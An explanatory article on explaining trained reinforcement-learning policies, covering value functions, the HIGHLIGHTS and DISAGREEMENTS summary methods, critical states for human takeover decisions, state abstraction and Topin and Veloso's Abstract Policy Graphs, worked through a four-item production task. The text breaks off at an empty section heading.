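# Explaining reinforcement-learning policies by value functions, by feature importance and by programs read from neurons

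## What there is to explain in a trained policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. After each action, the environment returns a number, called the reward, and training adjusts the agent to increase its total reward. Training produces a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state the agent may meet. Such policies play video games and Go, and control robots. For hard tasks, the policy is usually a neural network, which outputs an action but no reason for it.

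Explainable reinforcement learning tries to explain why a policy acts as it does. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, organise 49 representative papers and trace the recent interest in the field to an explainable AI project at DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, covers more than 250 papers and finds that researchers don't agree on how to classify them.

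### States, actions and values

The usual mathematical description of such a task is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward function R(s, a, s′). A discount factor γ, at most 1, sets how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones. Some states may be terminal, meaning that the task ends there. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. In most cases below, a state is a list of features, such as joint angles or which items a robot holds.

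A policy π assigns an action π(s) to each state. (Some policies assign probabilities to several actions instead.) Two functions measure how well the agent will do under it. The state value V(s) is the total future reward that one should expect from state s if the agent follows its policy:

V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ], starting in s,

where E stands for the average over whatever is random and r₀, r₁, r₂ are the rewards of successive steps. The action value Q(s, a) is the total to expect if the agent takes action a first, whether or not its policy would have chosen a, and follows the policy from then on:

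Q(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ].

For a deterministic policy π, the value of a state is the value of the action the policy takes there, so V(s) = Q(s, π(s)). OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an online course in reinforcement learning, explains that the value of a starting point is the reward received there plus the value of the next state. Under the best possible policy, V(s) is the largest action value in s, and the best action is the one with that value.

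V and Q are defined for a particular policy, so a promising state can have a low value for an agent that plays it badly. In large tasks, the agent has only approximate V and Q functions learned from experience, and errors in them can make an explanation based on them wrong.

### A production task with four items

Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, devised a family of tasks, PrereqWorld, that is simple enough to check by hand. The agent manufactures items and can hold at most one of each. Some items require others as prerequisites, and making an item normally uses its prerequisites up. (A parameter sets the chance that a prerequisite survives. In the instance here that chance is zero, so nothing is random.)

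Their worked example has four items, and the goal is to make item 1. Items 1 and 2 each need items 3 and 4, item 3 needs item 4, and item 4 needs nothing. The agent has four actions, one to make each item. Trying to make an item that it already holds, or one whose prerequisites are missing, takes a step but changes nothing. The step that finishes the task earns 0, every other step earns −1, and γ is 1. The value of a state is therefore minus the number of steps the agent will take before the finishing one.

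Four digits describe a state, one for each item from 1 to 4, with 1 for "held" and 0 for "not held". Of the sixteen combinations, the eight that include item 1 are terminal. The values of the rest follow by working backwards from the goal:

- In 0011 the agent holds items 3 and 4 and can make item 1 at once. V(0011) = 0.
- In 0010 it lacks only item 4. Making it costs one step and leads to 0011, so V(0010) = −1 + 0 = −1.
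- In 0001 it holds item 4 and can make item 3, but this uses up item 4 and leads to 0010. V(0001) = −1 + (−1) = −2.
- In 0000 it can make only item 4, which leads to 0001. V(0000) = −1 + (−2) = −3.

From nothing, then, the best plan is to make item 4, item 3, item 4 again, and item 1.

Holding item 2 changes none of these values. No other item requires it, and holding it doesn't prevent the agent from making any other item, so the same plan works from 0100 as from 0000, and likewise for the other three pairs of states. The agent may well start with item 2, since the task begins in a random non-terminal state. The table also gives the action values for an agent that plays optimally after its first move.

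| State | Q, make 1 | Q, make 2 | Q, make 3 | Q, make 4 | V | Optimal action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | −4 | −4 | −4 | −3 | −3 | make item 4 |
| 0001 | −3 | −3 | −2 | −3 | −2 | make item 3 |
| 0010 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −1 | −1 | make item 4 |
| 0011 | 0 | −4 | −1 | −1 | 0 | make item 1 |
| 0100 | −4 | −4 | −4 | −3 | −3 | make item 4 |
| 0101 | −3 | −3 | −2 | −3 | −2 | make item 3 |
| 0110 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −1 | −1 | make item 4 |
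| 0111 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | make item 1 |

Most wrong moves waste one step. The exception is making item 2 in state 0011, which uses up items 3 and 4 and sends the agent to 0100, three steps further from the end, so the action value is −1 + (−3) = −4. In 0111 the agent already has an item 2, so the same action does nothing and wastes only one step. Item 2 therefore changes one action value but does not affect any state value or optimal action. Whether an explanation counts item 2 as relevant depends on which of these quantities it starts from.

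Topin and Veloso solved their tasks by value iteration, which repeatedly applies the formula for Q to every state, taking the best action each time, until the values stop changing. This method uses no neural network, and when the table has only eight rows, printing it explains the policy about as well as anything could. The table soon becomes too long to read, because 15 items, the size they used for most of their tests, give 32,768 states, and their largest instances have more than a billion.

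### The network and its inputs

In larger tasks, a neural network replaces the table. The network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function such as tanh, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. The result is the neuron's response, which the neurons in the next layer take as input. Training sets the weights. A network for PrereqWorld could take the four digits of the state and return four scores, with the highest score deciding the action. A neuron might correspond to "item 3 is still missing", but nothing in the network has to.

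OpenAI's sample policy network has two hidden layers (layers between input and output) of 64 neurons each. Wang, Xiao and colleagues used smaller networks in *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation* (2023) because they wanted to explain neurons one at a time. They analyzed a layer of four neurons in a policy that balances a pendulum, ten in a policy for a simulated two-legged runner, and eight in a policy that steers a car along a lane.

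Such agents differ in how the value function relates to the policy, which matters for explanations that rely on the value function. Some agents learn Q and take the action with the highest action value, so the same network is both value function and policy. Wang and colleagues trained the pendulum and runner policies with a method that learns a policy and a value function together, using a separate network for the value function. For the pendulum, that second network had two hidden layers of 64 neurons, far more than the policy had. It helps to train the policy but is not used to choose actions afterwards, so an explanation computed from it concerns the policy only indirectly. The driving policy came from supervised learning on about 200,000 pairs of images and controls, which does not require a value function.

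The car also shows why one should distinguish state from observation. A state is a complete description of the situation, while an observation is what the agent receives, which may be incomplete. The steering network receives a colour image of 200 by 320 pixels from a front camera. Wang and colleagues describe what one of its neurons responds to in terms of the car's distance from the centre of the lane and its heading error, the angle between the car's direction and the lane's. The network never receives either number. Such a description can still be accurate, since the image carries information about both, but it uses quantities that the researchers chose. They concede that quantities picked in advance may be too coarse to capture what a policy has learned. In PrereqWorld the agent receives the full state, so this problem does not arise.

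### One decision or the whole policy

A person may want to know why the agent took a particular action or how it behaves in general. Researchers call an explanation of a single decision local and an explanation of the entire policy global. Saulières adds an intermediate kind, which explains a particular sequence of steps.

In practice, explaining one action does little to help people predict how a policy will behave elsewhere. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) is meant for people who must choose between agents or decide how much autonomy to give one. A driver who can anticipate where a self-driving car will do badly is readier to take over, and an explanation of one past turn is little help with that. Topin and Veloso object to purely local explanations on similar grounds, because a list of the features behind one action leaves out the actions that should follow, which a supervisor needs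 to know to decide whether to trust the system. In state 0001, for instance, "item 4 is there and item 3 is not" explains why the agent makes item 3, but not that it will have to make item 4 a second time.

Milani and colleagues point out that a global explanation, which summarises a policy's long-term behaviour, has to drop detail to be readable.

A decision tree can explain a policy both globally and locally if it is small. Each inner node compares a feature with a threshold and sends the case down one of two branches, and each end point, or leaf, holds an action or a number. The optimal policy for the four-item task needs only two tests. If the agent does not hold item 4, it makes item 4. If it holds item 4 but not item 3, it makes item 3. If it holds both, it makes item 1. Item 2 does not appear in the tree. The whole tree is a global explanation, and the route from the top to one leaf,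 called the decision path, is a local one. Learning algorithms can grow such trees from examples to predict a network's actions or, as Wang and colleagues do, the responses of a single neuron.

### Three answers to "why did the agent do that?"

Suppose that a neural network has learned the four-item task perfectly, and that in state 0001 the agent makes item 3.

An explanation by value describes an action's consequences. Making item 3 leads to a total of −2, and every other action leads to −3. This shows that any other action would waste one step, but it does not identify which part of the state made the difference.

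An explanation by feature importance identifies which inputs affect the agent's choice. Without item 4, the agent would make item 4 instead. If it were given an item 3, it would go on to make item 1. Being given an item 2 would change nothing. Items 3 and 4 therefore affect the choice, and item 2 does not. These changes are easy to test when the input is four digits, but it is much less clear what "taking away" a feature means when the input is a camera image.

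A policy can also be explained by rules that describe individual neurons in its network. For example, if a neuron responds strongly whenever the agent holds item 4 but not item 3, and weakly otherwise, the readable rule "item 4 held and item 3 not held" describes that neuron. Such a rule is specific to this network, because another network could choose the same action in every state without containing such a neuron. Explanations by value functions or feature importance need not be specific in this way. The rule also doesn't show how much the neuron influences the action, which may be very little even if the neuron follows the rule closely.

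Wang and colleagues, whose method produces rules of this last kind, mention the other approaches in one sentence of their review of earlier work. They write that policies can also be explained "by searching for abstract state with value function", citing HIGHLIGHTS, or by feature importance, citing Topin and Veloso. An abstract state is a set of states grouped together in an explanation because the agent treats them alike.

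The labels do not fit the two papers. HIGHLIGHTS uses a value function to score each state by the gap between the highest and lowest action values. It picks individual states from recordings of the agent and shows them to people with the steps just before and after, rather than forming abstract states. Topin and Veloso do search for abstract states, which they join into an Abstract Policy Graph, a map of how the agent moves from one group of states to another. They need both a value function and feature importance because they measure a feature's importance by how much the average state value varies with that feature.

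Milani and colleagues, who include Topin and Veloso, classify both HIGHLIGHTS and Abstract Policy Graphs as explanations of the whole policy. They put HIGHLIGHTS among summaries made from stretches of experience and Abstract Policy Graphs among methods that extract abstract states. Their separate class for feature importance holds explanations of single actions, and includes both decision-tree policies and heat maps over images. Value and feature importance are different kinds of evidence about a policy, but a single method can use both.

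## Choosing the states where the decision matters most

Most of what an agent does is routine, so a person who stops watching early or loses attention may miss the few moments that show whether it is any good. Amir and Amir compare this problem to that of sports scouts, who judge players from videos of selected moments. HIGHLIGHTS makes such a video of an agent automatically. It selects states where, according to the agent's own action values, a bad choice would lead to a much worse outcome. For example, missing a highway exit can cause a long delay, while taking one city turn rather than the next may hardly change the arrival time.

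*Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) gives a good argument for selecting states this way. Suppose that a person supervises a robot and can take over from it. She has no reason to intervene unless she thinks the choice of action matters, and then she needs to know whether the robot will choose well. If she has already watched the robot in the states that its values mark as decisive, and approved of what it did, she can leave it alone in similar ones. She then has to take over only in states that she considers decisive but the robot's values don't mark as such. A handful of states can prepare her for this if she generalises correctly from them to new situations, which Huang and colleagues admit is a considerable burden.

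HIGHLIGHTS needs only a simulator, the policy and its action values, which can come from a table or a neural network.

### How HIGHLIGHTS builds a summary

The importance of a state s is the gap between its highest and lowest action values:

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a).

Amir and Amir took this measure from research on agents that teach other agents, where the teacher can give only a limited amount of advice and has to choose when to give it.

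In the experiments, the algorithm runs the agent through 50 simulated games, computes the importance of the state at each step, and builds a summary of five clips. Any state can enter the summary until it is full. After that, a new state replaces the least important one in the summary only if it is more important. The algorithm stores the clips in a priority queue, a list that keeps the lowest-scoring item ready for removal. Each clip shows 40 consecutive states, made up of the chosen state, the 29 before it and the 10 after it, because a viewer could learn little from a single frame about what the agent was trying to do.

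After choosing a state, HIGHLIGHTS skips the next 50 steps so that the clips don't overlap. A fairly important state can therefore exclude a much more important one that follows soon after. Accepting this drawback lets the algorithm work while the agent is running, without storing whole games.

If the most important states resemble one another, the five clips may all show nearly the same thing. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new state with the most similar state in the summary, using some measure of distance between states, and replaces that state's clip only if the new state is more important. A less important state can therefore stay in the summary unless a similar but more important one replaces it.

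In the four-item production task, state 0011 has the highest importance, I(0011) = 0 − (−4) = 4, because making item 2 there is the one serious mistake. Each of the other seven non-terminal states, including 0111, has an importance of 1. Item 2 therefore affects state importance but not the state values or the policy.

In the same task, suppose that a summary limited to two states holds 0011 and 0000, and that the agent reaches 0011 again in a later run (ignoring the 50-step gap). Basic HIGHLIGHTS compares the new state's score of 4 with the lowest score in the summary, which is 1, and replaces 0000 with a second copy of 0011. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares the new state with the 0011 already in the summary and, because the new one is no more important, keeps 0000.

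### The Ms. Pac-Man experiments

Amir and Amir tested the summaries on agents that play Ms. Pac-Man, a game in which the player eats pellets in a maze and avoids ghosts, or eats the ghosts after finding a power pellet. Each agent computed its action values as a weighted sum of seven features, without a neural network, and had at most four moves to choose from. The three agents differed only in how long they had trained. After 200, 400 and 2,000 games, their average scores were 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points, respectively.

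Participants recruited online watched summaries of two agents side by side, with the score hidden, and chose the agent they would like to play on their behalf. They earned ten cents for each correct choice. In the first experiment, 40 people judged every pair of agents with each of three kinds of summary: HIGHLIGHTS, the first five clips of the agent's play ("First"), and five clips drawn at random ("Random").

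People chose the better agent more often with HIGHLIGHTS. The odds of a correct choice were 12.09 times as high as with First and 2.38 times as high as with Random. These are ratios of odds, not of percentages: if someone had a 60% chance of choosing correctly with random clips, an odds ratio of 2.38 would raise it to about 78%. Both differences were statistically significant. (For the second, the paper prints p = 0.001 next to a chi-squared value of 6.93, which with one degree of freedom gives about 0.008.)

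The advantage over First held for all three pairs of agents. The advantage over Random was significant only for the 400-game and 2,000-game agents. Amir and Amir suggest that the two weaker agents were too alike to tell apart with any summary, while the weakest and the strongest differed so much that random clips were enough. The opening clips worked worst for this last pair. The best agent took more risks early in the game, and some viewers concluded that it would soon die.

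The second experiment, with 48 people, compared HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, HIGHLIGHTS and Random. Both algorithms beat random clips, this time across all the pairs, with odds ratios of 5.15 for HIGHLIGHTS-DIV and 3.06 for HIGHLIGHTS. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV did better than HIGHLIGHTS only on the hardest pair (odds ratio 4.2, p = 0.007). Participants often cited a clip in which a ghost caught the weaker agent as the reason for their choice on that pair.

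People's confidence did not reliably follow their accuracy. In the first experiment, participants were no more confident with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips on the pair where HIGHLIGHTS helped them most. Amir and Amir think that viewers may not realise how much a short summary leaves out. A summary also doesn't show how common each situation is, so a viewer can give one striking event too much weight.

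### Many actions and a single terrible one

The gap between a state's highest and lowest action values can be a poor measure of its importance when an agent has many actions. For example, a car on an empty highway can always swerve into the barrier. If the agent's actions include that swerve, nearly every state has a large gap, and the measure no longer picks out the states where a sensible driver has to be careful. Amir and Amir acknowledge this problem and note that an agent would never consider the worst action.

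One remedy is to compare the best action with the average one, as Huang and colleagues do. Another is to compare the best action with the second best, which Huber and colleagues introduced in work that combines summaries with heat maps. Amitai and Amir (2021) also used this comparison in *I Don't Think So*. The production task shows the drawback of each remedy.

| State | Best minus worst | Best minus average | Best minus second best |
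|---|---|---|---|
| 0011 | 4 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Each of the other seven | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |

Averaging weakens the signal, and would weaken it further if the agent had more harmless actions. The signal disappears if the best action is compared with the second-best, because in 0011 the agent could also waste just one step by trying to make item 3. That version measures how much the agent loses by taking the second-best action, so it is a poor guide for someone who worries about the worst action the agent could take.

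Clifford F, Jay and colleagues (2025), in *Know your Trajectory*, multiply the gap between best and worst by a second term. The term that worked best reflects how close the agent is to its goal, as measured by the state value. They rank whole runs by average score, which let them test the measure on good and bad runs recorded throughout training. In LunarLander, a simulated landing task, the five top-ranked runs earned an average reward of 207 and took 319 steps. The top five by the gap alone earned 117 and lasted the full 1,000 steps. In Acrobot, a simpler task, the top runs averaged 68.8 steps with the second term and 70.0 without it.

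This is evidence that the new measure finds successful runs, but finding decisive moments is a different aim. Multiplying by closeness to the goal favours states in which the agent is already doing well. Amir and Amir want a summary to include the agent's failures too, and seeing a failure helped their participants with the hardest pair. Clifford F and colleagues did not test their explanations on people, and they concede that the ranking is less informative once an agent is fully trained and nearly all its runs are equally good.

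### When the agent's values are wrong

Suppose an agent plays the production task perfectly but has learned a value of −1, instead of −4, for making item 2 in 0011. Its behaviour is unchanged, since it never takes that action, but I(0011) falls to 1 and the state no longer stands out. Importance thus depends on value estimates for actions the agent avoids, which it has little opportunity to correct.

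Amir and Amir found a possible sign of this. When they asked people which kind of summary was more helpful, the preference for HIGHLIGHTS was significant only for the agent trained longest. The weaker agents' inaccurate values may have led to a poor selection of states, although these agents also had fewer skills to show. As a remedy, Amir and Amir propose combining importance scores from several agents. In *Agent Strategy Summarization*, Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2018) suggest using human judgement, for instance by having people program their own agents and looking for situations that their programs treat differently.

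Huang and colleagues instead reply that the errors are informative. A prospective passenger should want to know if a self-driving car's values do not mark a red light as a state where stopping is vital, or if they mark slowing down as vital when the road ahead is clear.

They tested whether people notice such errors with 72 participants, using the video game Pong. Each person either saw a hand-made set of critical states, with at most one error, or just read that the policy wins 95% of its games. A wrong action in a critical state sharply reduced people's trust (p < 0.0001). A missing critical state, or a wrongly included one, had no significant effect on trust. The reply depends on people noticing these last two kinds of error, in which the agent treats the wrong states as decisive. Even after seeing a set with no errors, almost half said they would take over in one of the critical situations.

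Their second study used two neural networks trained to steer a car through highway traffic. One policy crashed about once every 700 steps and the other once every 640, but the second also failed in some simple situations that the first could handle. To avoid showing ten near-identical states, the researchers took the most critical 10% of 10,000 recorded steps, sorted them into ten groups by the outputs of the network's last hidden layer, and showed some participants the most critical state from each group. The other participants saw a minute of driving or randomly chosen states.

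Of the 60 participants, those who saw the critical states were significantly more willing to take over from the worse policy than from the better one (p = 0.001). The others did not make this distinction. When asked directly how much they trusted each policy, participants who had seen the critical states also reported more trust in the better one, but the difference was not significant.

### Agents without action values

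Some agents learn a policy without learning Q. If the policy assigns probabilities to actions, Huang and colleagues can use its entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread. A state is then critical if the entropy is low, meaning the policy strongly prefers a few actions. This works only if the policy is less certain in other states, and ordinary training can produce a policy that is nearly certain everywhere. They therefore used a training method that rewards randomness as well as success, so that the agent acts randomly where the choice hardly matters. They still found action values more reliable, because a policy can learn to raise its entropy without changing its behaviour.

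*CARL* (2025), a method for training agents, treats high entropy as the sign of a critical state, on the reasoning that a model spreads probability across several options when the decision is hard. Its measurements show higher entropy in the states that most affect the outcome. The two rules can both be right for policies trained differently, because high entropy can mean either that the choice doesn't matter or that the agent hasn't learned which option is best, and entropy alone can't distinguish these cases.

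*Ranking Policy Decisions* (Pouget, Chockler and colleagues, 2020) measures what happens when a simple default, such as repeating the previous action, replaces the policy's decision. The method needs neither Q nor probabilities. It runs the policy many times, switching to the default in a random selection of the states visited, and records whether each run reaches a chosen reward. A state ranks high if switching there is associated with failure. The ranking formulas come from software testing, where engineers use them to find the lines of code most likely to contain a bug.

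To check the ranking, Pouget and colleagues let the policy decide only in the top-ranked states and used the default in all others. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, this recovered 90% of the original reward with the policy deciding in 31% of the states and 22% of the steps. With a random ranking, the policy had to decide in 65% of the states and 69% of the steps. The result is less impressive in some Atari video games. In StarGunner, the policy had to decide in only 40% of the states, but the agent spent 99% of its steps in them. In six of the 23 Atari games, the method never recovered 90% of the reward. Pouget and colleagues did not test the method on people and say that strong claims about interpretability would require such a study.

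Their measure also differs from Q, which gives the value of departing from the policy once and then following it again. Pouget and colleagues apply the default every time the agent returns to the state during a run. In the production task, an agent that has just made item 4 and reached 0011 would by default repeat that action, change nothing, and stay there forever. Making item 2, the worst action by Q, would add only four steps. Which decisions count as important therefore depends on which default is chosen and how long it applies.

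### Comparing agents and deciding when to take over

Two agents can agree in their most important states and still differ greatly in skill. Pouget and colleagues compared a good CartPole policy with a poor one and found that the two chose the same action in 80% of the top-ranked tenth of states. Most of their differences were in lower-ranked states. This is a problem for anyone who chooses between agents by watching a separate summary of each.

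Amitai and Amir's DISAGREEMENTS algorithm looks for states in which two agents would act differently. One agent plays while the algorithm checks at every step what the other would have done. When their choices differ, the second agent branches off for a few steps, then returns to following the first. The agents later swap roles, since the one that leads determines which states come up. To rank the disagreements, the algorithm puts both agents' values on a common scale and adds them to get a joint value for each state. A disagreement is important if the two branches end in states with very different joint values. Two ways of overtaking the same car would score low if they lead to nearly the same state.

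In one study, 74 people tried to identify the better of two agents that play Frogger, a game about crossing a busy road and a river. For every pairing of the three agents tested, participants who saw the agents' disagreements chose correctly significantly more often than those who saw a separate summary of each agent. The gap was largest when one of the two was the expert, which scored about twice as much as either of the others. The expert's separate summary included a clip of the frog hopping back and forth between logs, which viewers took for indecision.

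A second study asked 45 people which of two highway-driving policies gave more weight to a factor such as speed or distance from other cars. The advantage of showing disagreements was less clear in this study, because they helped significantly with one pair of policies but not with the other, and most participants found the two methods equally useful.

The same idea helps people judge whether an agent has changed for the better. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), participants corrected an agent's moves in a grid world and then decided whether to accept the updated policy. They made better decisions after watching the old and new policies in the layout where the two policies' scores differed most. This comparison also countered their tendency to assume that feedback always helps.

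Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025), in *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, consider a person who can take over from an agent for a fixed number of steps but incurs a penalty for doing so. They do not assume access to the agent's action values. One of their methods searches for the set of recordings that best summarizes the agent's behavior. It scores each set by how well a simple model, trained only on the states and actions in that set, predicts what the agent does elsewhere.

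In a pilot study, people gave collisions too much weight. After a summary with crashes, they tended to pick whichever agent crashed, regardless of its speed or lane changes. For the main study, with 160 participants, the researchers built a driving agent that was competent in three lanes but could only accelerate or only brake in the leftmost one. People who watched a high-scoring summary were better at recognising when to take over than people who watched a low-scoring one (p = 0.02). The study did not include a HIGHLIGHTS summary, so it does not show whether predicting the agent's actions is a better basis for choosing clips than state importance.

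## Grouping states that the agent treats alike

A map of the whole policy, such as an Abstract Policy Graph (APG), includes the states that a summary made of clips leaves out, where the viewer would have to guess what the agent does. A supervisor can find the group that contains the current state, read off the next action, and follow the arrows to see what comes next. Topin and Veloso also suggest using such a map to look for loops in the agent's behaviour and to check that the agent ignores features it should ignore.

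All of this depends on putting the right states together, and there are several reasonable definitions of when two states are alike.

### What makes two states alike

Researchers were grouping states long before anyone used the groups to explain policies, because a program has less to learn if it can treat many states as one. They call this state abstraction. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, sorted the existing definitions into five classes. The table applies four of them to the eight non-terminal states of the production task. (The other class compares action values under every possible policy.)

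| Two states are alike if they share | Groups in the production task |
|---|---|
| rewards and transitions for every action | 8: no two states match |
| the optimal value of every action | 5: 0000 with 0100, 0001 with 0101, 0010 with 0110; 0011 and 0111 stay separate |
| the best action and its value | 4: 0000 with 0100, 0001 with 0101, 0010 with 0110, 0011 with 0111 |
| the best action | 3: the four states where the agent makes item 4, the two where it makes item 3, the two where it makes item 1 |

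The strictest definition treats two states as alike only if every action gives the same reward and the same chance of moving into each group from both states. A single difference prevents it from merging any states in this task. Making item 2 has different results in 0011 and 0111, so these two states are not alike. Making item 4 leads from 0010 to 0011 and from 0110 to 0111, so 0010 and 0110 are not alike either. The same reasoning separates 0001 from 0101, and then 0000 from 0100.

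This is too strict for someone who wants to know what the agent will do. The agent never makes item 2, so it behaves the same in 0011 and 0111, and a map of its behaviour can treat them as one state. Someone who may have to override the agent has more reason to keep them apart, because a serious mistake is possible only in 0011.

Li and colleagues' classes come from research on learning, which aims for a smaller MDP where an agent can still choose well. Topin and Veloso build their groups after training and only want to describe the transitions under one policy. The result is a Markov chain, which has states and probabilities of moving between them but no actions to choose. Even outside explanation, abstractions for a fixed policy have received little attention. *Forward and Backward State Abstractions for Off-policy Evaluation* (2024) notes that hardly anyone had studied them for using data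 collected by one policy to estimate how well another would perform, and proposes conditions for that purpose.

Exact matches are also rare in large tasks. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, point out that exact abstraction doesn't help where no two situations are quite the same, and they study groups of states that are nearly alike. Any such method needs a tolerance, and the choice of tolerance can determine whether the map is useful.

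### Finding groups inside a deep Q-network

*Graying the black box* (Zahavy, Baram and Mannor, 2016) looks for groups in the internal responses of deep Q-networks, neural networks that learn action values, here from the screen of a video game. Similar screens can require different actions. In Seaquest, for instance, a few pixels show whether the player's submarine has picked up a diver. Surfacing refills the air supply if a diver is on board, but otherwise the player loses a life.

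For each game, Zahavy and colleagues recorded how the 512 neurons in the network's last hidden layer responded to 120,000 game states. They then mapped the states with t-SNE, an algorithm that tends to place states with similar responses close together. They coloured the points by the network's value estimate or by features such as the player's position, and clicked on points to see the corresponding screens. They picked out clusters by eye, worked out what the states in each had in common, and traced how the agent moved between clusters.

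In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the map showed a plan with two stages. The agent first digs a tunnel through the left side of the wall, staying in the clusters for this stage until the tunnel is finished. Then it keeps the ball above the bricks for as long as it can. One cluster contained states caused by a bug in the game emulator, which sometimes lets the ball through before the tunnel is complete. The network gave these states high values, as it did states with a finished tunnel. Zahavy and colleagues take this as a sign that the network had learned something about how the game works and did not rely on the pixels alone.

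The maps also helped explain failures. The Seaquest agent scored about 5,000 points, compared with about 100,000 for human experts. Its clusters separated states with and without a diver, but its value estimates did not rise when a diver was available, and it sometimes shot at divers as if they were enemies. In Pacman, states in which a bonus box was visible had lower values, although the box is worth 100 points. Training had capped every reward at 1, so the box earned the agent no more than an ordinary pellet.

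Topin and Veloso object that a person has to form these groups and find what the states in each have in common. Zahavy and colleagues agree that choosing features by hand takes work, and they propose an automatic version, the semi-aggregated Markov decision process. It clusters states by their position on the t-SNE map and their estimated value. It also takes into account the states just before and after each one, so that a cluster tends to cover a continuous stretch of play. A move from one cluster to another counts as a skill. The researchers tried models with 15 to 25 clusters and chose among them by four criteria, including how well the model reproduced the network's values. For Breakout, the chosen model recovered most of the plan they had found by hand, and none of 10,000 models built from random clusters scored better.

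A small grid world shows how much the clusters depend on the way the states are described. An agent walks to a ball and then back to where it started, and its route out overlaps its route home. Clusters based on position alone mix squares where the agent is going out with squares where it is coming back. When the researchers changed the coordinates to give the return journey its own part of the map, the clusters matched what the agent was doing. For the Atari games, the researchers rely on the network to have learned a suitable representation by itself.

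### How APG Gen builds a graph

Topin and Veloso's algorithm, APG Gen, takes as input the policy, its state values, and a set of recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. Transitions saved during training are sufficient. The algorithm does not use the network's internals.

1. Discard every transition in which the present policy would have acted differently, and sort the rest into groups by action.
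2. In every group, score each feature by how much the state value depends on it.
3. Find the highest score in any group. If it is greater than a threshold ε, split that group in two by that feature, score the features again in both halves, and repeat.
4. When no score is greater than ε, the groups are the abstract states. For each one, count how many of its transitions lead to every other group, and divide by the total to get probabilities. Transitions that finish the task lead to a special end state.

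The score is the Feature Importance Ranking Measure, or FIRM. For each value of a feature, one takes the average state value over the states in the group that have it, and FIRM is the standard deviation of these averages. With a binary feature f, this comes to

I_f = (q₀ − q₁) √(p₀p₁),

where q₀ and q₁ are the average state values of the states with f = 0 and f = 1, and p₀ and p₁ are the shares of the group that those states make up. Only the size of the score matters for splitting. A feature that is constant within a group scores 0, so the algorithm never splits the same group by it again.

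Ideally, two states would be grouped together if the agent's actions had the same distribution at every step from then on. Checking this would require an expectation over all possible futures, which takes a lot of computation and requires knowing the transitions from every state. The state value is already an average over the agent's future, and most learning methods produce it anyway, so Topin and Veloso use it instead. They reason that states with similar values lead to similar rewards, so the agent probably treats them alike. The algorithm would also work with another measure.

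In the worst case, the running time is proportional to the number of transitions and to the square of the number of features. Each split makes one more feature constant, so a transition goes through at most as many rounds of scoring as there are features, and each round takes one pass over the features.

The method handles only binary features efficiently. Other features, such as a joint angle, must first be turned into yes-or-no questions. The method uses these questions only for splitting, so the policy and the value function can keep their original inputs.

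### A graph for the four-item task

Suppose that the set of transitions contains each of the eight non-terminal states once. Sorting them by action gives three groups. In the group where the agent makes item 4, the value is −3 in the two states without item 3 (0000 and 0100) and −1 in the two states with it (0010 and 0110). The score of item 3 is therefore

(−3 − (−1)) × √(½ × ½) = −1,

which has size 1. Item 2 scores 0, because the average value is −2 whether or not the agent holds it. In the other two groups all values are equal, so every feature scores 0.

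Topin and Veloso set ε to the smallest difference in value between the best and second-best action, which is 1 in this task. The algorithm splits a group only if a score is greater than ε, so it stops here. Half the transitions from "make item 4" lead to "make item 3" and half to "make item 1". The graph thus predicts the next action with a probability of only one half, although nothing in the task is random.

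Predictions further ahead are less accurate too. After making item 3, the agent always makes item 4 and then item 1. The graph doesn't record whether the agent has made item 3, so it gives the agent an even chance of making item 3 again. From "make item 4", it predicts an average of four actions to finish the task, but the true average is three.

With any ε below 1, the algorithm splits the group by item 3 and the graph becomes an exact chain:

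neither item 3 nor item 4: make item 4 → only item 4: make item 3 → only item 3: make item 4 → both: make item 1 → end.

Every arrow now has a probability of 1, and item 2 has disappeared. This is about the best one could hope for from a map of the policy. The map has half as many states as the table of values and shows that the agent has to make item 4 twice.

The threshold goes wrong because Topin and Veloso equate FIRM for a binary feature with the expected change in value when the feature switches from 0 to 1, and they choose ε accordingly. In this example, gaining item 3 raises the value by 2, from −3 to −1, but the score is 1. In general, FIRM is at most half the difference between the two averages, because √(p₀p₁) is never more than ½. Topin and Veloso do not make this calculation, but it follows from their formula. A threshold of 1 can therefore leave states in the same group when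 their values differ by 2, or by much more if the feature is rare. A feature present in 1% of the states could change the value by 10 and still score just under 1.

Even for the same policy, the score and the graph also depend on where the transitions come from. In complete runs, one starting in each of the eight states, the agent passes through 0010 three times as often as through 0000. With transitions from these runs, item 3 scores only about 0.87, and the graph shows a probability of ¾ that the agent makes item 1 next.

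APG Gen also explains single states by listing the features it used to create the state's group. Topin and Veloso state that the agent is oblivious to changes in any other feature, but this is true only among states in which the agent takes the same action. APG Gen first divides states by action, without reference to features, so the list can omit the most obvious reason for a decision. For state 0000, the division in the exact chain is based on item 3 alone, yet giving the agent an item 4 would change its action. Adding the features that have the same value throughout the group, such as the absence of item 4, would repair the explanation. Topin and Veloso seem to include such features when they describe one abstract state in an eight-item task, in which the agent holds items 2 and 3 and makes item 1.

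### Tests on larger production tasks

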